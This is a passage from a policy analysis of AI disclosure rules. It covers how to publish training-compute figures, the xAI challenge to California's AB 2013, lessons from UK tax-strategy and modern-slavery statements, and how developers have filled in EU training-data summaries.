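**Delay** deals with most worries about strategy, but an annual statement delays different runs by different amounts. If the year ends in December and the statement appears in March, readers learn about a January run after 14 months and a December run after three. A fixed delay would be fairer. The company could post each run's entry 12 months after the run ended, or when it released the model if that came first. The board would approve the year's entries together in the next statement.

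Even then, readers could sometimes work out a delayed figure by subtraction. The invented company used 2.47 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the year. If it published that total and every entry except the abandoned run C, anyone could subtract the published entries from the total to get run C's 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company should instead combine run C with its small experiments in one line of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP until the delay ends.

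Publishing training compute as a range hides a developer's efficiency but still shows the approximate scale of training. A range such as "between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP" is useful to readers, but "more than 10²⁵" gives them almost no information about a frontier model. The law should set the width of the range, since companies would otherwise choose wide ones. The regulator should always receive the exact number.

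**Redaction** suits the governance account, where a single sentence may be dangerous to publish. SB 53 already requires developers to describe what they redact and why. A stronger rule would require them to send the regulator the full text and their reasons, and would let the regulator order publication if the reasons were poor.

Some outsiders also know much of this already. A chip seller knows how many chips it delivered, a cloud company can see how long a customer used them, and large investors ask about both before they invest billions. Amazon and Google each sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it while building competing models. Still, contracts limit how these companies use what they know, and a small rival or a foreign developer has no such access. Outside knowledge weakens the claim that a compute total is a closely held secret, but it doesn't prove that publication would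 be harmless.

Belfield argues that publishing plans, or disclosing them to a government, shouldn't raise competition-law concerns the way sharing them with a select group of competitors would.

### California's training-data law

The legal limits of forced publication are now before an American appeals court, in a case about data rather than compute. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have made publicly available in the state since January 2022, with a few exemptions, for example for military systems, but none for small companies. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on 12 topics:

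1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
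10. when the developer collected the data
11. when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

The law doesn't specify how much detail a high-level summary needs, and early in 2026 Mondaq found no official guidance distinguishing an adequate summary from one that exposes a trade secret. A developer could write "the public internet" under the first topic or name ten thousand websites. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave general categories, such as public information, data from partners and synthetic data, and neither named a specific dataset. A law that requires a number under a stated counting rule gives developers less room to be vague.

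xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, and posted a brief summary of its own the next day. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company made three constitutional claims and asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026, in an order that PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes in detail.

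**Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and xAI argues that forced disclosure destroys a trade secret. This argument has precedent. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

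Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too abstract. The company had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and never claimed that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. A developer challenging a compute law might have a stronger case, because its utilisation on a particular training run is a much more specific secret than its datasets. *Monsanto* also suggests that a disclosure law should state from the start which figures the regulator may publish, so that nobody can later claim that the government broke a promise of confidentiality.

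**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company report to the government from those that, like AB 2013, make it inform the public directly. Unless laws of the second kind regulate commercial speech, they generally face "strict scrutiny", a test they usually fail. He thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because it helps people choose between AI products. California therefore had to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, but the company had to show that it was likely to win.

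xAI also argued that the law is vague because it doesn't define "dataset". The judge noted that xAI used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, reports Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the law remains in force meanwhile. Even a decision for California would settle only whether to block the law temporarily.

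The risk extends beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling on speech could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

### Facts and predictions

A ruling on climate disclosure gives a better idea of how a compute law would fare. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, also at a preliminary stage. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated three kinds of information differently:

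| Climate disclosure | Result | Nearest equivalent in a compute law |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own emissions, and those from energy it buys | Allowed to proceed | Compute on its own chips and on rented ones |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties | Probably unconstitutional | Compute behind models or synthetic data bought from others |
| Predictions of climate risk to the business | Probably unconstitutional | Planned runs and forecasts of a model's dangers |

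The last column is an analogy that a court might not accept, but it suggests that a compute total for a finished run is the safest item to publish. A governance account limited to past decisions also looks fairly safe, since "the committee stopped run C on 9 September" is a historical fact. It would be riskier to require a company to publish its view of how dangerous next year's models will be, because the court objected to making companies express subjective judgments on a politically contested subject.

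Compute disclosure is harder to defend as commercial speech than emissions disclosure when a company keeps the model for internal use. The court counted emissions figures as commercial speech because they matter to investors, and Judge Bernal counted training data because it matters to customers. An internal model has no customers. Investors might still care how much the company spent on it, but the main reason to disclose the training run is public safety, which isn't a commercial transaction. One of the three judges in the climate case would have blocked the emissions figures as well. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he argued in dissent that company-wide figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

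An American legislature should therefore collect evidence of how investors and customers would use compute figures before it passes the law. It should also put the publication duty and the confidential filing requirement in separate clauses, so that the filing requirement stays in force if a court strikes down the publication duty. Outside the United States the First Amendment doesn't apply, and disputes would probably be mainly about trade secrets.

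### Telling the government instead

Americans for Responsible Innovation would have developers give the government precise figures on the automation of AI research, but give the public very few. In quarterly filings, developers would report what share of their research compute goes to work that AI systems do autonomously, and what share of the results a person checks. They would also have to show whether human reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work. Softer estimates, such as how many researchers' hours the AI replaced, could only supplement these measures.

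The group adapted the design from the forms that listed American companies file each quarter and after major events. Investors can read those forms, but the AI filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The government would publish an annual report that combines all the developers' figures. Companies would publish their own summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, which the group considers less commercially sensitive. Companies would still have to publish safety frameworks, test results for released models and regular risk reports, so the confidentiality would apply mainly to information about automation.

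Under this design, the government would learn far more than Californians learn from AB 2013. The design should also encourage candour, because no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, and developers that corrected honest mistakes would also be protected. Automation is a sensible subject for confidential filing because the figures change quickly, they come from inside the company, and a rival could learn from them how to speed up its own research.

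But outsiders can't tell whether the government reads the filings or acts on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it that depositors had never seen. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors hadn't made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. The proposal reduces this danger by giving government examiners a role beyond reading forms.

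Confidential files also attract thieves. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator for listed companies, and took unpublished company reports. Under the proposal, security should match the sensitivity of the filings, but an office holding every frontier developer's plans would be an exceptional target. Regulators could reduce the damage from a breach by not collecting what they don't need, such as source code or model weights.

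An annual aggregate protects individual figures less than it seems to when only a few developers report. Suppose three developers used a total of 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One that used 5 × 10²⁷ can work out that the other two used 4 × 10²⁷ combined. With only two developers, each could work out the other's exact figure. Statistical agencies often withhold totals for this reason. The public also can't see from the total which developer is an outlier, so an aggregate can't replace company statements for accountability.

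### A proposed division

The table below is a proposal that no legislature has adopted. Its choices are based on the arguments in this section, not on any test. "Immediately" means in the next annual statement, unless the table gives an earlier time. "After a delay" means 12 months after the run ends or when the company releases the model, whichever comes first, unless the table says otherwise. The regulator would receive everything, including the exact figures behind any published range.

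The drawback of keeping chip counts confidential is that outsiders couldn't check a compute total against the hardware and would depend on the regulator to do it.

| Item | Publish immediately | Publish after a delay | File confidentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute totals** | Company total for the year | Total for each run | Full calculation, active parameters, training tokens |
| **Run dates** | – | Month of start and end | Exact dates and pauses |
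| **Chips** | – | – | Number, type, chip-hours and utilisation |
| **Sites** | Country or state of each large site | – | Which run used which site |
| **Planned runs** | – | Planned total, beside the final total | Plans, before training starts |
| **Governance decisions** | Decision-makers, thresholds, and decisions and exceptions for released models | Decisions and exceptions for unreleased models | Board papers and details of dangerous capabilities |
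| **Security** | Whether the company met its stated standard | – | Protective measures and known weaknesses |
| **Incidents** | Warning to anyone at risk, at once | Cause and response, after a fix or 90 days | Full report, by the legal deadline |
| **Automation of AI research** | Company's summary of human oversight | Annual total for all developers, if enough of them report | Quarterly figures and sudden changes |

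## What happened when large companies had to publish tax strategies

Since 2016 the UK has required large businesses to publish a yearly tax strategy explaining their approach to tax. Like a governance account, it must describe in words how a company manages a risk that outsiders can't see, and it is probably the best-studied precedent for one. HMRC, the tax authority, hoped public scrutiny would discourage aggressive tax avoidance.

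### What the law requires

Schedule 19 of the Finance Act 2016 makes the head of a large group responsible for publishing a tax strategy online, free of charge, every financial year. According to HMRC's guidance, *Publish your large business tax strategy*, a UK business must publish if its turnover was above £200 million or its balance sheet was above £2 billion in the previous year. If a multinational group's worldwide turnover exceeds €750 million, its UK companies also need a strategy. HMRC's Large Business Directorate deals with about 2,000 of the largest businesses, which gives a rough idea of the scale, although the rule for multinationals also covers some very small British subsidiaries.

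The Finance Act lists four topics, all limited to UK tax:

1. how the company manages tax risk, and its governance arrangements
2. its attitude to tax planning
3. how much tax risk it is prepared to accept
4. how it deals with HMRC

The guidance adds that the board of directors should approve the strategy. The Act's paragraphs on content and publication don't mention the board, and the government had already dropped its plan to make one named director accountable. Companies must republish their strategy each year even if it hasn't changed.

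Companies do not have to publish how much tax they paid, so readers get a company's own description of its attitude to tax but no figure to compare it with. The government first proposed that companies also publish facts showing how they were applying the strategy, and any target they had for their effective tax rate (tax as a share of profit). Freedman and Vella explain in *Section 161 and Schedule 19* (2016) that the government dropped the requirement for facts partly because businesses feared revealing commercial secrets. It dropped the target after most businesses said they didn't have one.

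If a company publishes nothing, HMRC sends a warning notice giving it 30 days to publish a compliant strategy without penalty. After that it may owe £7,500, another £7,500 once the strategy is six months late, and £7,500 for each further month. A company that was a full year late would owe £60,000, or 0.03 percent of a £200 million turnover. HMRC can also penalise a company for leaving required information out of its strategy, but not for failing to follow the strategy.

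Xia (2024) points out in *Qualitative Disclosure as a Tax Enforcement Mechanism* that nobody has to audit the published strategies. But HMRC considers whether a company's conduct matches its strategy when rating the company's tax risk, and Xia thinks this makes outright lies unlikely. It probably does little to discourage vagueness, since a vague strategy matches almost any conduct.

HMRC let companies choose how much detail to give because it believed flexibility would reduce the risk of "sanitised 'generic' tax strategies". Freedman and Vella predicted the reverse before most companies had published anything. They expected phrases such as "we respect both the letter and the spirit of the law", which cautious and aggressive companies could both use. They also cite a brochure in which the accounting firm EY offered to help clients "benchmark well to what your peers publish". Companies that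 bought this help would be unlikely to publish anything distinctive.

The government's evidence was also weak. HMRC's researchers had interviewed 35 people at large companies and found that businesses willing to take more risk tended not to have written strategies. Freedman and Vella objected that relying on this finding confuses correlation with causation. Companies may write strategies because they are already cautious, in which case forcing a reckless company to write one won't make it more cautious.

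### What American companies published

In *Brass necks and boilerplate*, Belnap (2019) examined how more than 600 American multinationals responded to the law. He did the work for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance.

He began with a list of American groups with British subsidiaries and ran ten Google searches for each. Those searches turned up about 92 percent of the strategies he eventually found. For the remaining groups, he looked through their websites and repeated the searches under the names of their British subsidiaries. If he still found nothing, he checked Companies House, the public register of British companies, to confirm that the group had an active business in the UK.

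Belnap lists 71 companies for which he found no strategy, including UPS, Home Depot, Delta Air Lines and the New York Times. He describes them as 12 percent of the sample, but it is unclear what total he used. If he collected 600 strategies and the 71 companies were additional to those, the share was closer to 11 percent.

To measure copying, Belnap used a program that finds phrases shared by two documents. A match had to be at least six words long, and the program tolerated small differences, so a company couldn't hide a copied sentence by changing the name in it. He recorded each strategy's highest overlap with any other. The average was 30 percent and the median 22 percent. Nike's strategy had an 86 percent overlap with that of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the furniture maker Herman Miller's had a 95 percent overlap with another company's.

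Only 8 percent of the most similar pairs of strategies came from companies in similar industries. The shared text therefore more likely came from an adviser's template or another company's website than from similarities between the businesses.

Most strategies were short. The average was 621 words, and Ingram Industries published only 136. Belnap lists 145 companies whose strategies had at least 35 percent overlap with another or fewer than 425 words. Of these, 105 met the overlap threshold and 40 were listed only because they were short. A long strategy was not necessarily original. Newell Brands published 1,817 words, but 76 percent of the text overlapped with another strategy.

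A few companies took the exercise seriously. Procter & Gamble, whose highest overlap was 3 percent, disclosed that agreements with tax authorities gave it certainty about the tax on more than 70 percent of its global earnings. Sonoco, a packaging company, published its income and tax by region, although the law didn't require any figures. Most companies could have given useful information under the four topics but chose not to.

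Companies that paid tax at lower rates tended to have more copied text, but the link was weak. A tax rate ten percentage points lower went with about one extra point of overlap, and all the factors Belnap measured together explained only about 7 percent of the differences in overlap between companies.

The study has other limits. Belnap couldn't tell a missing strategy from a well-hidden one. Under HMRC's guidance, the public should be able to find the strategy easily, so either would be a failure. He compared American companies only with one another, so he would have missed text copied from a British company. Overlap also doesn't show whether a strategy is true, since two honest companies could use the same adviser's paragraph and an original strategy could be false.

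### What happened when a campaign named the companies

In a field experiment, Belnap (2022), in *The Effect of Intermediary Coverage on Disclosure*, tested whether publicity makes companies comply. He and the Tax Justice Network produced a public report and a media campaign that targeted a random selection of companies with no strategy or a poor one. The others served as a control group. After six months the results were:

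| Company's position at the start | Response | Targeted | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | Published one | 59% | 17% |
| Poor strategy | Improved it significantly | 7% | 0% |

Because Belnap chose the targets at random, the campaign is the likely cause of the 42-point difference in the first row. It had a far smaller effect on the quality of the strategies. On average, the targeted companies that began publishing wrote worse strategies than companies that had complied from the beginning, mainly because those that responded quickly wrote poor ones. Belnap concludes that many of the responses may have been symbolic.

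The campaign had no measurable effect on share prices. In a small survey, tax executives reported actual or expected pressure from HMRC, as well as pressure from outside advisers, the campaigners and investors. The threat of a regulator reading the report may therefore have mattered more than the public's reaction.

The experiment may also have made the earlier figures too low. The campaign's report was presumably *Brass necks and boilerplate*. If it named only the targeted companies, it left out companies in the control group that also had no strategy, so the true rate of non-publication was higher than 12 percent and the list of 145 is incomplete.

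### More text, but no measurable change in tax

Publishing a tax strategy might have made companies behave better even if the document was dull. Bilicka, Casi and colleagues looked for such a change among multinationals headquartered in Britain in *Tax Strategy Disclosure* (2021; published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2025).

The study compared companies that had to publish a tax strategy with smaller ones that didn't, before and after the law, from 2010 to 2019. It left out the largest groups, which had to start reporting their taxes country by country at about the same time. Separate tax strategies hardly existed before 2016, so the study compared what companies wrote about tax in their annual reports. Software trained on hand-sorted examples picked out the relevant sentences.

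The researchers scored the writing for boilerplate and specificity. The boilerplate score is the share of three-word phrases that appear in at least 5 percent of that year's documents. The specificity score is the share of words that refer to people, places, organisations, times or numbers.

After the law took effect, the companies it covered wrote significantly more about tax strategy in their annual reports, but they also used more boilerplate. Tax avoidance, which the study measured mainly through effective tax rates, did not fall significantly. The 2022 draft included 120 companies, 57 of which had to publish. The later sample included 206 companies, 69 of which had to publish, according to Forbes' *Increasing Corporate Tax Disclosures*.

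Bilicka and colleagues also found that the separate tax strategies were "sticky", meaning that they changed little from year to year. This is unsurprising, since a company can meet its duty by republishing the old text. Press attention to the covered companies increased, but journalists had little they could check. Casi told Folkestad (*Tax disclosure requirements*, 2025) that disclosure risks serving as greenwashing "when the content cannot be verified".

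A more hopeful result in the draft was that companies that had received little press coverage became more specific after the law. The later version reports similar responses even among groups of companies that might have behaved differently, so relying on the earlier finding would be unwise.

The study doesn't show what share of British companies complied. Nearly all the covered companies in the draft had a separate tax strategy, but the researchers had started with 113 companies and dropped 38 for which they found none. They thought these companies' British operations were probably too small for the law to apply. That may be right, but the exclusion partly explains the high rate.

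Xia reached a similar conclusion with a different sample of companies listed in London. Tax rates didn't change significantly, even among companies with valuable brands or subsidiaries in tax havens, which had the most to fear from bad publicity. The data can't rule out an effect of up to 2.3 percentage points on the tax rate in companies' accounts and up to 1.2 points on the rate of tax paid in cash. Any effect was too small for either study to detect.

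### Whether numbers work better

The closest comparison in Britain is a rule that required companies to list all their subsidiaries and where each one was. In 2010 the charity ActionAid found that about half of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, hadn't done so. It publicised their failure and petitioned Companies House to enforce the rule, and almost all of them complied within two years.

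Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde studied this campaign (Tax Justice Network, 2014). According to an extract in Tax Research UK's *Public pressure on corporate tax behaviour works*, the companies ActionAid identified as non-compliant later had higher effective tax rates, which suggests that they avoided less tax. ActionAid didn't choose its targets at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of this. Published tax strategies may also create less pressure, because a company's "attitude to tax planning" is harder to turn into a newspaper story than a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.

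In a country-by-country report, a multinational states its revenue, profit, tax and number of employees in each country. This makes it easy to see, for example, that a subsidiary with three employees earned a billion dollars. Most companies file these reports only with tax authorities. *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Joshi, 2020) found that effective tax rates rose by one to two percentage points at companies that had to file.

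That is better than the result for tax strategies, but the public never saw the reports. Filing may have worked because the reports went to tax authorities, which could open investigations. However, tax authorities are allowed to use the reports only for high-level risk assessments, according to Boie, Wegener and Olbert in *Don't Fear the Sunlight*.

Evidence on published country-by-country figures comes mainly from European banks, which had to start publishing them after the financial crisis. Overesch and Wolff (2021), in *Financial Transparency to the Rescue*, found that the tax rates of affected banks rose. Joshi, Outslay and Persson (2020) found that banks' subsidiaries shifted less profit, but found no clear change in the tax banks paid overall. An EU directive now extends the requirement to multinationals in other industries with revenue above €750 million. Soffe cites an estimate that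 groups of this size account for about 95 percent of the profits shifted to tax havens. Most of these multinationals have until the end of 2026 to publish their first reports, so it is too early to judge the result.

Britain could have gone further by itself, because Schedule 19 lets the Treasury require companies to include country-by-country figures in their tax strategies. The Treasury had not used that power by January 2019, when Belnap published his study of American companies.

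Each year since 2015, Australia's tax office has itself published large companies' total income, taxable income and tax payable online, using figures from their tax returns. The companies don't write any of the text and can't choose where the numbers appear. Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod (2018), in *Public Tax-Return Disclosure*, found that some private companies acted to avoid being on the list, and that private companies on it paid slightly more tax. Investors reacted badly to the disclosure.

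Requiring companies to publish numbers has therefore worked somewhat better than requiring narrative, but the results are still unimpressive. *Corporate Tax Disclosure*, an academic review, found little evidence that disclosure rules meant to raise tax revenue had done so.

Factual disclosures can also be incomplete. American companies publish lists of their significant subsidiaries, and *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* compared these with the lists the companies gave the American tax authority from 2005 to 2013. Companies were more likely to leave a subsidiary off the public list if it was in a tax haven. Researchers discovered this only because the tax authority held a second list. Outsiders would likewise struggle to notice a training run missing from a public register unless someone else held records of the company's computing.

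Confidential filings can also change what companies say in public. Grant and Rego (2024) found that once American multinationals had to file confidential country-by-country reports, they wrote less in their public reports about operations in countries that aren't tax havens. The researchers suspect that companies were playing down their business in high-tax countries to make the public text fit the confidential figures. If so, agreement between the two documents doesn't show that either is accurate.

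### The same problem with modern slavery statements

Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act is a second example of narrative disclosure. It requires businesses with turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on forced labour. The board must approve the statement, and the business must link to it from its homepage.

The statement's content is largely optional. The Act suggests subjects that it "may include", such as staff training and checks on suppliers, and a company can comply by stating that it took no steps. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but can't fine it directly.

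An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40 percent of companies weren't complying, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gave a similar figure two years later. Large listed companies did better. The Financial Reporting Council's *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022) examined 100 of them and found that about one in ten had published no statement. Only about a third of the statements it covered were clear and easy to follow.

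The gap between 40 percent and one in ten is probably due to the kinds of company involved. Listed companies have compliance departments, and investors who might notice a missing page. The government also had no complete list of the businesses that section 54 covers, whereas HMRC knows its largest taxpayers well.

Approval by directors didn't prevent poor documents under either law, and it may not make a company more cautious. In a 2008 survey by Freedman and Vella, a few tax specialists described a "golf course syndrome", in which directors were keener to reduce the company's tax than its tax staff were. An AI developer's board could likewise be more eager to release a model than its safety team is.

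### What software can check

HMRC may soon find missing strategies more easily. The accounting firm Azets writes in *HMRC’s expanding use of AI in tax avoidance* that HMRC is using AI to search public information at scale, and expects it to spot strategies that are absent, outdated or hard to find on a website. Azets cites no HMRC document for this, and it sells tax advice, so it benefits if companies worry. The claim is still plausible, because Belnap found most of the strategies with ten simple searches per company.

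Software can detect a missing tax strategy more easily than an uninformative one, because checking whether a strategy exists takes only a list of companies and a search engine. The law also requires companies to state that they regard the document as fulfilling their duty, which gives the software a standard phrase to search for. Recognising an uninformative strategy requires some knowledge of what the company left out.

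| Question | What the software needs | Could an empty document pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a strategy? | A list of covered companies and a web search | Yes |
| Is it recent? | The publication date | Yes |
| Does it cover the four topics? | Headings or key words | Yes |
| Is the text copied? | Other companies' strategies | Yes, after some rewording |
| Is it specific? | A count of names, dates and numbers | Yes, if the details are irrelevant |
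| Is it true and complete? | Reliable records from outside the document | No |

The specificity score is easy to fool. Take this invented sentence:

> On 3 March 2027 Dr Patel briefed the board in London on our models.

The sentence about Dr Patel scores about 36 percent, because five of its 14 words are part of a date, a name or a place. The most specific tax strategy in the draft by Bilicka and colleagues scored 19 percent. Yet readers can't tell from the sentence what Dr Patel told the board or what the board decided. Copying is now also easy to disguise, because a language model can rephrase another company's strategy in seconds.

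Software is more useful for comparing a company's documents with one another. It could flag a tax committee that appears in the strategy but not in the annual report, and a person could then ask about it. This works only on companies that make definite claims, so a regulator that relied on it would mostly find discrepancies at the more forthcoming ones.

### What carries over to AI developers

The clearest lesson is that companies filled the four topics of Schedule 19 with text that commits them to very little. Those topics look a lot like the ten subjects of California's SB 53, and a governance account organised in the same way would probably have the same result. It needs dated decisions and exceptions, the sort of facts that the British government proposed requiring in tax strategies and then dropped. Developers will make the same objection about commercial secrets, and legislators should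 have an answer ready before they consult.

British companies can publish their tax strategies almost anywhere online, and Xia argues that this weakens scrutiny by making the documents hard to find. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by posting every disclosure statement on one page. It could also publish the compute totals itself from confidential filings, as Australia does with tax data.

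Public criticism would probably get a missing statement published, but the regulator would have to judge whether the statement was adequate. HMRC's 30-day notice is a reasonable model if the regulator also uses it for inadequate content. The regulator could publish its reasons for rejecting a statement to show other companies what falls short. Penalties of £7,500 would not deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

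Other findings transfer less well to AI, mainly because there are so few frontier developers. The abandoned American reporting rule would have covered no more than 15 companies. One official could read 15 statements in a few days, and journalists would notice at once if OpenAI or Google failed to publish. Failure to file, which Belnap found in at least a tenth of the companies studied, is therefore unlikely to be widespread among AI developers.

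Boilerplate would be harder to measure with so few documents. Bilicka and colleagues count a phrase as boilerplate if it appears in 5 percent of documents. In a set of 15 statements, every phrase would count, because even a phrase that appears only once is in nearly 7 percent of them. Readers would do better to compare each company's statement with its previous one. A small industry can also agree on a template more easily than 2,000 businesses can, which would leave even close readers with little to compare.

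Compute is also less well defined than tax. A tax bill follows from detailed law and accounts that auditors have usually checked, whereas a compute total depends on choices such as whether to include the compute used for synthetic data. The modest success of publishing tax figures is therefore encouraging for compute disclosure only if the law first sets a rule for counting compute.

The two duties also differ in purpose. HMRC wanted companies to avoid less tax, and by that measure the strategies seem to have failed. A compute figure can be useful even if publishing it does not change how the company trains, because governments and researchers need to know how large training runs have become. The governance account is closer to the tax strategy, since its supporters hope it will make developers more careful. Researchers could use effective tax rates to test whether companies avoided less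 tax. There is no comparable measure of how carefully a developer handles risk, so a governance account could fail in the same way without anyone being able to prove it.

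## How AI developers have met the disclosure duties they already have

AI developers have had to publish documents about their models in the EU since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. It is too early for before-and-after studies like those economists ran on tax strategies, but a few researchers and campaigners have read the documents closely. In Europe, several big developers published nothing until the Commission could penalise them, and most of what they then published had little detail. In California, the biggest developers have published frameworks, but people disagree about what the frameworks commit a company to.

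### The European training-data summary

The AI Act's public summary of training data is the best test of compliance so far, because every developer has to fill in the same form. The AI Office published the six-page form on 24 July 2025. It covers the identity of the developer and the model, the sources of the data, and the steps the developer took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

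OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google and Mistral released major models before the end of the year. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that none of the three companies had published a meaningful summary. OpenAI and Google had only added very brief descriptions of the data to their model cards, the documents that accompany a release.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, built a system for grading the summaries that developers did publish. They chose six qualities to measure after reviewing research on technical documentation. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which reflects whether someone such as a copyright holder could act on the summary. They then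 wrote 242 checks, including 46 on scraped websites and 14 on data from users. However, outsiders can't inspect a developer's training data, so a tidy but false summary could still score well.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), by the same researchers, found five training data summaries in an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026. Four passed, including the summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the one for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, which got straight A's. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries using the form.

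The researchers guessed that these companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty existed but the Commission couldn't enforce it. They also argued that if small teams could fill in the form, well-funded labs could too. They are surely right about the workload, but a company fighting copyright lawsuits has good reason to name as few sources as possible, while a developer that already publishes its data reveals no secrets by listing them.

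### After the enforcement date

By about July 2026, Maynard, a blogger who keeps a dataset of the summaries, had found summaries on the official form for 11 models from seven providers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each filed at least one, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the grading system, reported finding 39 summaries, including some from all three of those companies, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December it had found 80, according to its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

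Some of that rise reflects new models and more thorough searching. But three major developers all started filing around 2 August, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Microsoft even published summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, 2023 models whose summaries weren't due until August 2027.

The quality was much less impressive. These are the lab's results for some of the best-known developers, with a Swiss research project for comparison:

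| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A, B+ | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C+, C | C | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+ to D | C to F | 1 |

Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded, 27 scored D+ or lower for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only six got an A or A+ for transparency, and European organisations wrote all six. All of OpenAI's summaries received the same pair of grades, although they cover products as different as GPT-6 Astra and an image generator. The matching grades suggest OpenAI reuses a lot of its wording, but letter grades are too coarse to prove it.

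**Missing documents.** The lab lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and don't appear to have one. Some of these cases are debatable. Google uses one document for a whole family of models, so it may believe it has already covered some of its 14 models on the list. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that this could be legal if Sol is a close derivative of Luna. Anthropic's gaps are easier to interpret. All six models are older than the ones it has covered, so it seems to have started with its spring 2026 releases and never published summaries for the earlier models.

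The true number may also be higher than 46, because Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, appear neither among the published summaries nor among the missing ones. In August the lab complained that MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary it could find. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published some.

**Vague documents.** The form has a field for the websites a developer crawled, but in August the lab found no developer that had named specific sites. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't identify the edition they had used, so nobody can look up which pages went into the model. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers, which website owners need to block them. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, so readers can't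 tell whether it filtered the data for that model. OpenAI and Anthropic had been similarly general under California's training-data law.

The documents were also hard to find. The Act requires developers to provide the summary alongside the model, but OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. The researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident.

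The best summaries came mostly from small or publicly funded developers of open models. Among the big companies, Anthropic and Mistral deserve some credit for writing a separate summary for each model. These summaries often show differences between models in the same family, such as the date each went on the market, that a single document for the whole family would hide.

The AI Accountability Lab accuses most developers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of the law. Developers can answer that the Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and that the AI Office's notes on the form let them protect business secrets. The lab's grades also have no legal force. But confidentiality is a poor excuse for omitting a crawler's name, since a crawler that identifies itself honestly gives its name to every site it visits. According to the lab, which cites the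 news site Euractiv, the AI Office is now investigating.

### California's frameworks

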